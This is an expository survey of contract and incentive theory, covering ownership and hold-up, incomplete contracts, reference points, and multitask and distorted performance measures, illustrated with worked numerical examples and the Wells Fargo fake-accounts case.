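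Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that earlier writers hadn't explained why an owner would behave any better once a takeover made her an employee, since she would be just as self-interested. They also saw a puzzle in the idea that mergers only reduce the costs of firms dealing with each other, because it would mean that nothing limits how large a firm should grow. On that assumption, the plant could buy the mine, keep paying the old contract price for coal, give the mine's manager all of the mine's profit, and do no worse than under separate ownership.

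### What an owner gets to decide

Their solution was to define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They called this a residual right of control, as opposed to the specific rights a contract lists. For example, a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, and the contract doesn't mention a second print run. If the book sells well, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

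Hart explains the theory with a contract between a power plant and a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the parties can't say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but worse for the plant, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can pay the mine to switch, but the mine can charge a high price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

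The plant will foresee that something like this may happen, and the damage is done before any bargaining starts. Suppose that the plant spends *i* on adapting its boiler to this mine's coal. With clean coal, this adds

4√*i*

to the plant's earnings. With dirty coal, it adds nothing. For simplicity, assume that clean coal costs no more to mine. One more unit of spending adds 2/√*i*, which equals its cost when *i* = 4. The boiler then brings in 8, for a surplus of 4.

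If the two sides will later split the return equally, though, the plant pays the whole cost of the boiler and gets half the return. It chooses *i* to maximise 2√*i* − *i*, which gives *i* = 1. The boiler then brings in 4, of which each side gets 2, and the surplus falls to 3. More generally, an investor who expects to keep a share *s* of the return spends 4*s*², and the surplus falls below its maximum by 4(1 − *s*)². Giving up a tenth of the return reduces the surplus by only 0.04, but giving up half reduces it by 1.

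The loss of 1 comes from the boiler improvements that the plant never makes. The mine's share of 2 is only a transfer between the two sides. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach an efficient deal, so the plant always gets clean coal, but the threat of dirty coal is enough to reduce the plant's investment.

The mine could pay the plant in advance to make up for the mine's later bargaining power, but the plant would keep that payment however little it spent on the boiler. The payment would help only if it depended on *i*. Hart points out that a contract can specify the plant's location, but perhaps not whether its boiler burns this particular coal efficiently.

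If the plant buys the mine, it can order clean coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. It then keeps the full return and invests 4. But the purchase weakens the mine manager's incentives. Suppose she used to own the mine. When she thought of a cheaper way to run it, she could adopt it and keep the savings. As an employee she needs permission, and her boss can demand a share in return.

In the table, her ideas save either 2√*j* or 6√*j* if she spends *j* developing them, and a boss takes half the savings. The figures are the surplus after subtracting the cost of each investment.

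| | Boiler | Ideas saving 2√*j* | Total | Ideas saving 6√*j* | Total with the better ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Manager owns the mine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Plant owns the mine | 4 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 10.75 |

The plant should buy the mine if the manager's ideas are worth little, and leave it independent if they are worth a lot. Neither arrangement reaches the first best. This also solves the puzzle about size. The plant's owner would like to promise to interfere only when it helps, but he can't write a contract that limits how he uses his residual rights, because they are by definition the powers that nobody could list.

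Grossman and Hart concluded that if a decision matters a great deal to one side and very little to the other, the side that cares should control it. If each firm's decisions mainly affect that firm, separate ownership is close to ideal. In 1990 Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many assets and many workers. They found that assets that work best together should have a single owner, and that people with indispensable skills should own the assets they work with. If only its manager could run the mine, the plant would gain little by buying it, because she could demand a large pay rise before switching to clean coal.

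Employment status matters less in this theory than in Simon's. Grossman and Hart consider an insurance company's salespeople. An independent agent owns her client list, while an employee doesn't. If the company owned the list and every other important asset in both cases, Grossman and Hart would count the two arrangements as equally integrated.

### Prisons and investors

The same reasoning applies when a government hires a private company to run a prison. The contract may cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail. But Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reported in 1997 that such contracts left significant gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A private operator can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking the contract. A government that owns the prison can forbid this, but its warden has less reason to look for better ways to rehabilitate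 prisoners.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny judged the case for private operation weak in maximum security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and stronger in places such as halfway houses. They cited some evidence of more violence in private prisons. Competition would strengthen the case for private schools and hospitals, because customers can leave one that cuts corners, but prisoners can't leave a prison.

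An investor who lends to the mine faces a similar problem, since no contract can list every way the manager might misuse the money. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that control should sometimes depend on how well the business is doing. When it does badly, the manager may want to keep it open to save her job, even though its assets would be worth more elsewhere, so the investor should take over. Hart reports that contracts between venture capitalists and start-ups often work like this. The investor may gain control of the board if earnings fall below an agreed level, and gives up most of its rights if the company does very well.

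### Can people contract on their payoffs instead?

The power plant can't say in advance which impurity will matter, but in Grossman and Hart's model it can work out how each level of investment will affect its eventual profit, much as a commuter can know how long a route usually takes without knowing what causes the delays. Without that forecast, the plant wouldn't know to spend 1 rather than 4. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that people who can forecast this much may not need to describe events. They can write a contract about what each will gain or lose, and fill in the physical details later.

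Tirole gives the example of a firm that pays for research. Suppose a useful invention would be worth 100 to the firm. Under the contract, the researcher describes a technique, and the firm either takes it for 80 or refuses it and pays nothing. The contract forbids any other deal between them. The firm will refuse a useless technique and accept a useful one, so the researcher earns 80 only if he succeeds, even though the contract does not describe the invention.

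The case is harder when the price should depend on something both sides know but a court doesn't, such as the mine's costs. Hart describes a procedure for finding the true cost. The manager reports her cost, and the plant may challenge the report by naming a lower one. If it does, she pays a large fine to an outsider and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures.

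Suppose the manager's true cost is 10 but she reports 16. The plant challenges her and says 10, so she can sell at 13. Selling would gain her 3, whereas she would lose 3 if her cost were 16. If she sells, she reveals that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant has to pay a fine to the outsider too. The plant will therefore challenge only false reports, and the manager does best to tell the truth from the start. The price can then depend on her cost, and the contract can give both sides the incentives that ownership would have given them.

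Maskin and Tirole's result has several conditions:

- The parties can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs.
- Both of them learn the relevant facts before they carry out the contract.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they are at least slightly averse to risk.
- The best contract treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect the parties' preferences.

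The last condition fails in the standard model of hidden effort. Even if a breakdown doesn't change the bindery owner's attitude to money, she wants to pay the repairer less after one because it is evidence of neglect. The result also doesn't make a contract complete. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, stresses that the parties may still do worse than if a court could verify everything. He also sets aside the cost of writing a contract, because economists have no accepted way to measure it. The objection therefore mainly concerns cases that people can't describe. It doesn't help the bindery owner, whose forecast left out the music teacher's departure.

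### Renegotiation and small doubts

Many of these schemes fail if the parties can change the contract later. Suppose the researcher offers the firm a useful technique for 80. If the firm refuses, both sides lose by walking away, so they will probably make a new deal. If they split the value equally, the firm pays 50, so it will refuse to pay 80 and the original promise is worth nothing. Tirole shows that when renegotiation is possible, no contract in this example can give the researcher more than half the value.

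The fines have the same weakness. The plant can't pay the manager its fine for a mistaken challenge, because she would then have a reason to refuse the sale even if she had lied. The money has to go to an outsider, but just before the plant hands it over, the plant and the manager would both prefer to split it between themselves.

Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal published a similar argument the same year. In their models, the number of possible situations is vast, the parties don't mind risk, and they can always renegotiate. Even the best contract is then no better than no contract.

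Maskin answered that this depends on the parties not minding risk. He would replace the fine for a mistaken challenge with a bet on a coin toss, in which the plant either pays the manager a large sum or receives the same sum from her. She gains nothing on average, so she has no reason to make a valid challenge fail, but a plant that dislikes risk will do a great deal to avoid the bet. A computer could toss the coin as soon as she presses the key that records her choice, so that they can't call off the bet at the last moment. If they call it off earlier, the plant still has to give her something in return, and a large enough bet makes this expensive.

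Maskin has the stronger logical argument, since most people dislike risk at least a little. But Hart knew of no real contract that used such a procedure, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published theirs. He admits that he was never very comfortable with the assumptions his own reply needed. He also doubts that the explanation is judges refusing to enforce such contracts, because he would expect smart judges to learn. He concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin had conceded in 2002 that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs, and that limited rationality might explain incomplete contracts. The two sides therefore came close to agreeing that an explanation should come from limited rationality, although neither had a complete one.

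In another reply, *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) accepted that the parties are rational but questioned how much they know about each other. They proved that, with even tiny doubts about the facts, the kind of challenge procedure that Maskin and Tirole rely on can fail to produce the truth or anything close to it.

The coal mine shows how this might happen. Suppose the plant is 99 percent sure that the mine's cost is 10, and the manager reports 16. If the plant believes she would never dare to lie, it should conclude that its own information is wrong. It then won't risk the fine by challenging her, so she can lie safely. The procedure works only if the plant trusts its own information more than her report, but a threat that makes lying seem unthinkable also makes her report more believable.

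*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* also shows that, for a broad class of goals, any procedure that takes place in stages can have a bad outcome as well as the intended one once such doubts exist. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, counters that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and so considers a narrower range of doubts. In the coal example, the manager would know her own cost for certain and only the plant would be unsure. Aghion and colleagues argue that when the parties have different information, good alternatives to the deal can improve the outcome, and that owning an asset is one way to have them. The manager who owns her mine, for example, can sell the coal to someone else.

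### Feeling entitled to what the contract allows

In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed a theory based on people's sense of fairness. They assumed that even a detailed contract lets each side do a slightly worse job without breaking it. A seller might supply poorer goods, or a buyer might hold back information that would make the seller's work easier. They called this shading, and assumed that people do it when they feel badly treated.

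The parties to a contract use it to judge whether they have been treated badly. If they agreed to its terms in a competitive market, neither blames the other for those terms or feels entitled to more than they allow. But each feels entitled to the best outcome within the terms that the other side could accept. A contract that leaves more outcomes open therefore gives the parties more cause for resentment.

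Hart illustrates this with a buyer who values a product at 20. The seller's cost of making it will be either 10 or 16, and both will see which, but they can't prove it in court. The buyer can fix the price at 10, but then they trade only if the cost is low. Or he can reserve the right to choose any price from 10 to 16, which lets them always trade. When the cost is low, he will choose 10. The seller had hoped for 16, so she feels short-changed by 6 and shades, which costs the buyer 6*θ*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. Offering her more wouldn't help him, because each extra unit in the price reduces his loss from shading by only *θ*.

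If the cost is high with probability *π*, the fixed price is better for the buyer when

10(1 − *π*) > (10 − 6*θ*)(1 − *π*) + 4*π*.

Suppose the cost is high one time in five. If *θ* is 0.5, the buyer makes 8 on average with the fixed price and 6.4 with the flexible one. If *θ* is 0.1, he makes more with the flexible price, about 8.3. So he may sensibly choose a fixed price even though it sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade. Bargaining can't solve this problem, because the parties can't write a contract that rules out shading.

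### Testing the theory in Zurich

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested these ideas on 328 students in 12 laboratory sessions of 15 rounds each. In every round the computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers, so nobody could build up a reputation. Because a seller could supply both buyers, sellers had to compete for business.

The product was worth 140 points to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Making it at normal quality cost the seller 20 points four times out of five and 80 otherwise. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Anyone who didn't trade got 10 points.

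Before anyone knew the cost, each buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract. An auction between the sellers then set the price in a rigid contract or the minimum price in a flexible one. The price in a rigid contract was always too low for trade when the cost was high. With a flexible contract, the buyer saw the cost and then picked a price between the auctioned minimum and 140, or between 95 and 140 if the cost was high. The seller saw the price and chose the quality.

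If everyone cared only about money, a buyer would earn 93 points on average from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one, so every buyer would choose the flexible one. The results of the five main sessions were very different from this prediction.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when cost was low | 94% | 75% |
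| Normal quality when cost was high | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| Share of contracts | 50% | 50% |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but shaded more often. If sellers had shaded only because they disliked unequal outcomes, they would have shaded more under rigid contracts, where buyers took almost all the gains. Buyers earned more from rigid contracts in all five sessions. Fehr and colleagues calculated that even the best prices would have raised buyers' average profit from flexible contracts only to about 73, which would not have closed the gap. About half the buyers said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to risk ending up with only 10 points, which helps to explain why so many still chose flexible contracts.

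Individual behaviour mostly fits the theory too. Of the 68 sellers in these sessions, 24 shaded only under flexible contracts and 27 never shaded. The 27 are weaker evidence, because purely selfish sellers would have behaved the same way.

Two variations tested the explanation more directly. In two sessions, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, so buyers had to pay 95 when costs were high. This was slightly less than they had paid before, but the share of sellers who supplied normal quality rose from 70 to 95 percent. In five other sessions, the computer drew prices at random from the earlier auction results instead of running an auction. Normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent, although prices were the same on average. Sellers seem to have accepted low prices more readily when competition had set them.

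The experiment shows that such a trade-off can exist, but not how often it matters. Fehr and colleagues chose numbers under which rigid contracts could do well, and they point out that more frequent high costs or less harmful shading could reverse the result. They also didn't let the parties talk, though real parties usually can. Their follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), added informal agreements and renegotiation. Hart reports that flexible contracts worked better when buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price, but the trade-off remained. Renegotiation helped rigid contracts because the parties could agree on a new price when costs were high.

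Hart and Moore's theory also offers a reason for the fixed wage that Simon took for granted. If the bindery owner could choose both her assistant's task and his pay each day, he could resent both choices. Fixing the wage in advance leaves only the task for him to resent. Hart and Moore showed that, under some assumptions, the best contract fixes the price and lets one side choose the task. The arrangement resembles employment if the buyer chooses and independent contracting if the seller does. The Zurich experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because its buyers chose prices and did not assign tasks.

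## Rewarding a measure that leaves out what matters, 1975 to 2002

A worker on a flat wage earns nothing extra by neglecting duties that his contract does not mention. Once his pay depends on a performance measure, he gains by moving time from duties it leaves out to those it counts, and he gains more when the incentive is stronger. An omission that did little harm under a flat wage can therefore do serious harm under incentive pay.

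The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for research and publications. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when an insurer pays too little, but seldom when it pays too much. The company also tracked how many claims staff paid within two days, and writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguous claim took time. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

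The university's rewards leave out teaching because it is hard to measure. The insurer tried to measure accuracy but counted only one of the two kinds of mistake. Economists later built models of both problems.

Holmström finds that Kerr offers rather little advice on what to do instead. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewards like these can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A university wants both research and good teaching, so the important question is how strongly it should reward research, and Kerr's examples can't show this.

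### Why pay often rises in a straight line

The strength of an incentive is easiest to define when pay rises by a fixed amount for each unit of output, as with a commission. The theory of the 1970s gave no reason to expect such contracts, since the best contract in that theory adjusted pay to whatever each result indicated about effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found a reason using a model in which the agent sees his results as they come in and can adjust his effort in response.

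This example uses invented numbers for the earlier salesman with a monthly target. He doesn't mind risk and can sell at most one machine a week. The chance of a sale is 60% if he works and 20% if he doesn't, and he dislikes a week's work as much as losing 40. His employer offers him 500 for selling at least three machines in a four-week month. He always works in the first two weeks. In the last week he works only if he has sold exactly two machines so far, which happens 43% of the time. Otherwise he has already earned the bonus or has no chance of it, so he takes the week off.

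A commission of slightly more than 100 per machine avoids all this. Work raises the chance of a sale by 0.4, so working is worth slightly more than 40 to him every week, whatever he has sold before.

In the model, the agent makes a choice like this in every period, knowing everything that has happened so far. His tolerance for risk doesn't change with wealth, so past earnings don't affect his willingness to take the next gamble. The principal therefore faces the same problem in each period and solves it the same way, with some base pay and a fixed bonus for each sale. Over the year, this adds up to a salary plus a commission on total sales, regardless of when the sales were made.

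When the periods are very short, total output follows a normal distribution and the agent works at a steady pace. The solution is the same as if he chose his average output once and the principal could use only linear pay. Each assumption looks unrealistic, but together they give the right answer. Mirrlees's scheme of rare, severe punishment is no longer attractive with such an agent.

If people respond to thresholds like the salesman's, firms' sales should bunch around the dates that matter for bonuses. Contracts for salespeople and executives typically tie pay to revenue nonlinearly. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) studied manufacturers and found that, after allowing for the ordinary business calendar, sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also moved with the fiscal year.

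The bunching fits the theory, but it could have several causes. People may have worked harder as the deadline approached, offered discounts, or brought forward orders that would have arrived a few weeks later. The firm gains from the extra work but gets little from an order that is only moved to an earlier date. The bunching therefore doesn't prove that bonus thresholds are a mistake.

Other models also lead to linear pay. Edmans and Gabaix assume that in each period the agent learns how lucky he is before he acts, and they obtain similarly simple contracts under less restrictive assumptions about his preferences and the noise. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018), the agent can gamble with the principal's output. Where his pay curves upwards, he gains by taking pointless risks. For an agent who doesn't mind risk and can't pay for losses,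 the most profitable contract that avoids this is linear. Economists have also justified linear pay by its performance in the worst case.

Holmström mentions, however, that companies commonly pay executives a bonus that is linear only between a floor and a ceiling. An executive near either limit is in much the same position as the salesman in his fourth week.

### How strong the incentive should be

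With linear pay, the principal has only two numbers to choose, the fixed pay and alpha. Suppose the result is *x* = *e* + noise, and the noise averages zero and has variance *σ*². The agent's gain, after subtracting the cost of his effort and of the risk he bears, is

alpha · *e* + fixed pay − *c(e)* − *r* · alpha² · *σ*²/2.

The principal's gain is (1 − alpha) · *e* − fixed pay. When the two are added together, the pay cancels out and leaves the surplus

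*e* − *c(e)* − *r* · alpha² · *σ*²/2.

The agent works until the marginal cost of effort, *c′(e)*, equals alpha. A small increase in alpha raises his effort by 1/*c″* times as much, where *c″* measures how quickly effort gets harder. Each extra unit of effort is worth 1 and costs him alpha, so it adds 1 − alpha to the surplus. The increase also makes his pay riskier, at a cost of *r* · alpha · *σ*² for each unit of alpha. These effects balance when

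(1 − alpha)/*c″* = *r* · alpha · *σ*², which gives alpha = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c″*).

The incentive should therefore be weaker if the agent dislikes risk more, the measure is noisier, or he responds less to pay. In the table, *r* = 1 and *c(e)* = *e*²/2, so effort equals alpha. The first-best surplus is 1/2 whatever the noise.

| Noise, *σ*² | Best alpha | Surplus | Surplus if alpha were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
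| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1 |

An agent who receives the full value of his output always works as hard as he would in the first best. But when the noise is 1, the risk he bears offsets the entire value of his work net of his effort, and when the noise is 3, the two sides would be better off not dealing with each other.

Firms often don't behave as the formula predicts. Holmström acknowledges that stronger incentives often accompany higher risk. *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2000) offers an explanation. In a settled business, a firm knows what its workers should do, so it can assign tasks and check that they do them. When business is uncertain, the firm knows less, so it leaves more decisions to the workers and pays them for output to give them a reason to choose well.

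The two arguments concern different kinds of uncertainty. A sales manager who doesn't know which customers in a new territory are worth visiting has good reason to let the salesman decide and pay him by results. But she also has reason to tie his pay less closely to results if she has trouble telling which sales were his. A study that compares pay with "risk" in general may pick up either effect.

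### Two tasks and one measure

So far the agent has had only one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave him several, partly because of an argument about whether to pay teachers according to test scores. When there are several tasks, pay affects how he divides his time among them as well as how hard he works.

Suppose the bindery owner's assistant folds booklets and checks them for faults. The owner can count the booklets exactly but has no measure of his checking. Write *e₁* for folding and *e₂* for checking, and let the cost to him be

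(*e₁*² + *e₂*² + *e₁e₂*)/2 − *e₁* − *e₂*.

Because of the *e₁e₂* term, each task becomes more tiring the more he does of the other. The last two terms mean that he enjoys a moderate amount of work, so he does some of each even on a flat wage. If he earns alpha for each unit of folding, he folds until *e₁* + *e₂*/2 − 1 = alpha and checks until *e₂* + *e₁*/2 − 1 = 0. The last two columns show the surplus if a unit of folding is worth 1 to the owner and a unit of checking is worth 1 or 2.

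| Alpha for folding | Folding | Checking | Surplus, checking worth 1 | Surplus, checking worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Nothing in this example is random, and the booklets are counted without error. If folding were the only task, the owner would set alpha at 1. With checking as a second task, an alpha of 1 does no better than a flat wage if checking is worth 1, and much worse if it is worth 2. As alpha rises, the assistant folds three times as much and stops checking.

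Holmström and Milgrom derived the best alpha for any such pair of tasks. Let *B₁* and *B₂* be what a little more of each task is worth to the principal. Let *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* measure how quickly each task becomes more costly to the agent as he does more of it, and *C₁₂* how much doing one adds to the marginal cost of the other. Then, if he does some of both,

alpha = (*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂*²/*C₂₂*)].

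The top line is the value of an extra unit of the measured task minus the value of the other work it crowds out. Each extra unit of folding crowds out half a unit of checking. If checking is worth 1, the top line is 1/2. If it is worth 2, the top line is zero, and a flat wage is best. If it is worth 3, the top line is −1/2, which means charging the assistant for each booklet he folds. He could avoid that charge by hiding some booklets, and then a flat wage is again the best the owner can do.

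When work on one task makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and the measured task should be rewarded more strongly than it would be on its own. This would apply to a professor whose research made lectures easier to prepare. Kerr's criticism of universities therefore depends on whether research harms teaching more than it helps.

The case for a flat wage is strongest when the agent cares only about his total working time and not how he divides it. Any reward for one task then draws all his time away from an unrewarded one. If both tasks are measured, he will work on both only if an extra hour on each earns him the same, so a noisy measure of one limits the performance pay for both. If one task is essential but unmeasured, the best contract has no performance pay, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. On a flat wage he still works for as long as he enjoys it, and he is willing to divide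 that time as the principal asks because he has no preference between the tasks.

Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time but homeowners' contracts rarely do, even though delays in home renovation are common and very disruptive. A commercial buyer can set quality standards and check that they are met, while a homeowner relies on the builder's courtesy, advice and attention to detail, all of which would suffer if the builder were racing a deadline. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline.

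The oil company BP may have got this balance wrong. Holmström thinks pressure on its exploration division for measurable results was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. It is much harder for a company to see whether crews follow every safety rule than whether a well finds oil, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry little risk.

### Fixed wages, rules and separate jobs

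A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by making other uses of the agent's time less attractive. The second method gives the principal several alternatives to performance pay.

The principal can decide who owns what the agent builds up. Suppose a salesman both makes sales and earns customers' goodwill, which nobody can measure well. If he works for himself, he owns the goodwill and will look after it. He also needs a high commission, or he would spend too much time pleasing customers and too little selling. If he is an employee, the firm owns the goodwill, and a flat wage leaves him willing to divide his time as the firm asks. Self-employment gives him stronger incentives but exposes him to more risk, so employment becomes better as sales or goodwill become harder to measure.

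Grossman and Hart explained ownership by the gaps in contracts and the bargaining that follows. Holmström and Milgrom's model offers a second explanation that is compatible with the first. In the model, courts enforce every contract perfectly, but ownership still matters because it determines who receives a return that cannot be measured and so cannot be written into a contract.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty in measuring performance influences whether firms use employees or outside contractors. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics firms that used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The employees earned fixed wages and sold only their own firm's products, while the representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other firms' products too. The best predictor of using employees was the difficulty of measuring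 an individual's sales. Most features that Williamson's theory emphasises, such as specialised training, made no significant difference.

Fast food showed a similar contrast when Holmström and Milgrom wrote. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's or Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus.

The principal can also forbid distractions. Suppose an hour of the assistant's time is worth 20 to the bindery owner, and *t* hours a day on his own business are worth 30*t* − 5*t*² to him. If he earned the full 20 for each hour of her work, he would spend one hour on his business, gaining 25 from time worth 20 to her. She could allow this and pay him a lower salary. On a flat wage he would spend three hours on his business, gaining 45 from time worth 60 to her. A ban is then better if he spends those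 hours on her work instead. In this example she should ban the business whenever his commission is less than half of what his work is worth.

Weak incentives and strict rules therefore tend to go together. An employer can let a salesman on commission run errands during working hours, but may need to forbid a clerk on a fixed wage from doing so. By the same reasoning, people who work from home should be more likely to have performance pay. Holmström concludes that many of the bureaucratic rules people complain about are a reasonable response to the difficulty of measuring work. The rules may even forbid an activity worth more than one they allow, because the worker values it so much that he is tempted to spend too long on it.

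A third alternative is to change the jobs. If the bindery had two assistants, one could fold for a piece rate while the other checked for a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom showed that, when tasks are small and easy to separate, the principal should give the easily measured ones to one agent and the rest to the other, even if the two agents are identical. Each task should also have only one person in charge, because paying two people for the same result exposes both to its risk.

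They were cautious about this part of the theory. Some tasks are hard to separate. For example, the person who folds a booklet also decides how carefully to fold it. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, showed that sharing tasks can be better than separating them when the conflict between tasks is severe or risk matters less. It may even be best for several agents to share the tasks that are hardest to measure.

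The principal can also choose an agent who cares about the neglected task. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) studies a company that wants both profit and social impact but can measure profit more accurately. The company may do best to hire a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, because it can then reward profit strongly without drawing too much of her effort away from impact. In the bindery, an assistant who hated sending out faulty booklets could be paid a higher piece rate with less risk to quality.

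Piece rates can work well when the rest of the organisation suits them. Holmström's example is Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer of welding equipment, which had to make several matching changes to avoid the usual problems with piece rates.

### Noise and distortion

The owner's count of booklets was accurate but covered only one of the two useful tasks. A measure can also reward work that has no value, as the insurer's did when it encouraged staff to overpay. George Baker studied such measures in 1992 and again in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002), where he describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk.

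Suppose only *e₁* is worth anything to the principal, but pay depends on *e₁* + *e₂*. The agent's cost is (*e₁*² + *e₂*²)/2, and nothing is random. In the first best he would choose *e₁* = 1 and *e₂* = 0, for a surplus of 1/2. But each activity earns him alpha per unit, so he sets both equal to alpha, and the surplus is

alpha − alpha²/2 − alpha²/2.

The first term is the value of the useful work, the second is what that work costs the agent, and the third is the cost of the useless work. The principal bears that last cost too, through the participation constraint. Surplus is highest at an alpha of 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At an alpha of 1, the agent does the right amount of useful work, but the cost of the useless work cancels the entire gain.

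This is the same formula as for an undistorted measure with a noise of 1, where the last term is the cost of risk. The losses are equal, but the remedies for noise don't fix distortion. Averaging a noisy measure over more jobs makes it more accurate, and noise doesn't matter to an agent who is indifferent to risk. With a distorted measure, more data would only give the principal a more precise estimate of *e₁* + *e₂*, and an agent who is indifferent to risk wastes just as much effort.

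Distorted effort can also produce a good measured result. At the best alpha, measured output is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as in the first best, but the principal gets only half as much useful work. Doubling alpha would double measured output and reduce the surplus to zero.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, combines the two properties in one formula. Suppose the principal values the tasks at *d₁* and *d₂* per unit and the measure gives them weights *y₁* and *y₂*. With the same cost of effort,

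alpha = (*d₁y₁* + *d₂y₂*) / (*y₁*² + *y₂*² + *rσ*²),

and the surplus is the first best multiplied by two fractions. One fraction depends on how closely the weights match the values. If both pairs are drawn as arrows, it is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. In Baker's example the angle is 45 degrees, so the fraction is 1/2. The other fraction falls as noise increases.

| What pay depends on | Noise, with *r* = 1 | Best alpha | Surplus |
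|---|---|---|---|
| *e₁* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *e₁* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| *e₁* | 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| *e₁* + *e₂* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| *e₁* + *e₂* | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

A principal may therefore prefer a distorted measure to an undistorted one that is too noisy. Here *e₁* + *e₂* without noise is better than *e₁* alone when the noise in *e₁* exceeds 1. Employees' preferences are a poor guide to the choice. Holmström observes that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, which are often only loosely connected with the value they create.

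Budde also shows that distortion can't be judged from the measure alone. If doing some *e₂* makes *e₁* easier, the agent should do some *e₂* even in the first best. In one such example from Budde, pay based on *e₁* + *e₂* achieves three quarters of the first best, compared with half if the tasks were independent. A manager choosing between measures therefore needs to know how people will respond to each one, as well as what it counts.

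The two activities can be the same task done under different conditions. In Baker's 1992 model, the agent learns something about the day's conditions before he acts. Suppose a repairer can tell which days his work will matter, but is paid by the hour. If *e₁* is his effort on useful days and *e₂* is his effort on useless days, the calculation is the same. The owner wants him to put more of his effort into the useful days, but his pay gives him no reason to.

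### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted its customers to use more of its products. It set sales goals for its branches, checked their progress daily and rewarded managers for meeting the goals. As the goals became harder to reach, employees began opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In the model, persuading a customer to open an account she wants is *e₁* and opening one without her knowledge is *e₂*, and the bank's count of accounts included both.

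When Holmström discussed the scandal in 2016, Wells Fargo had paid 185 million dollars in penalties. In 2017 the bank's own review raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts opened since 2009. In February 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the bank would pay 3 billion dollars to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the department, pressure to meet unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016 had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without customers' consent. Leaders of the retail division knew about the practices and did too little to stop them.

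The false accounts were worse than useless to the bank. Holmström notes that they should enter the principal's side of the model with a large negative sign, because the damage to the bank's reputation far exceeded any income from them. Suppose each unit of *e₂* does harm *h*. The surplus is then

(1 − *h*) · alpha − alpha²,

and the best alpha is (1 − *h*)/2. If *h* is 1/2, alpha should be 1/4. A bank that thought the false accounts were merely useless would set it at 1/2 and get no surplus at all. If *h* is 1 or more, any reward for the number of accounts does more harm than good.

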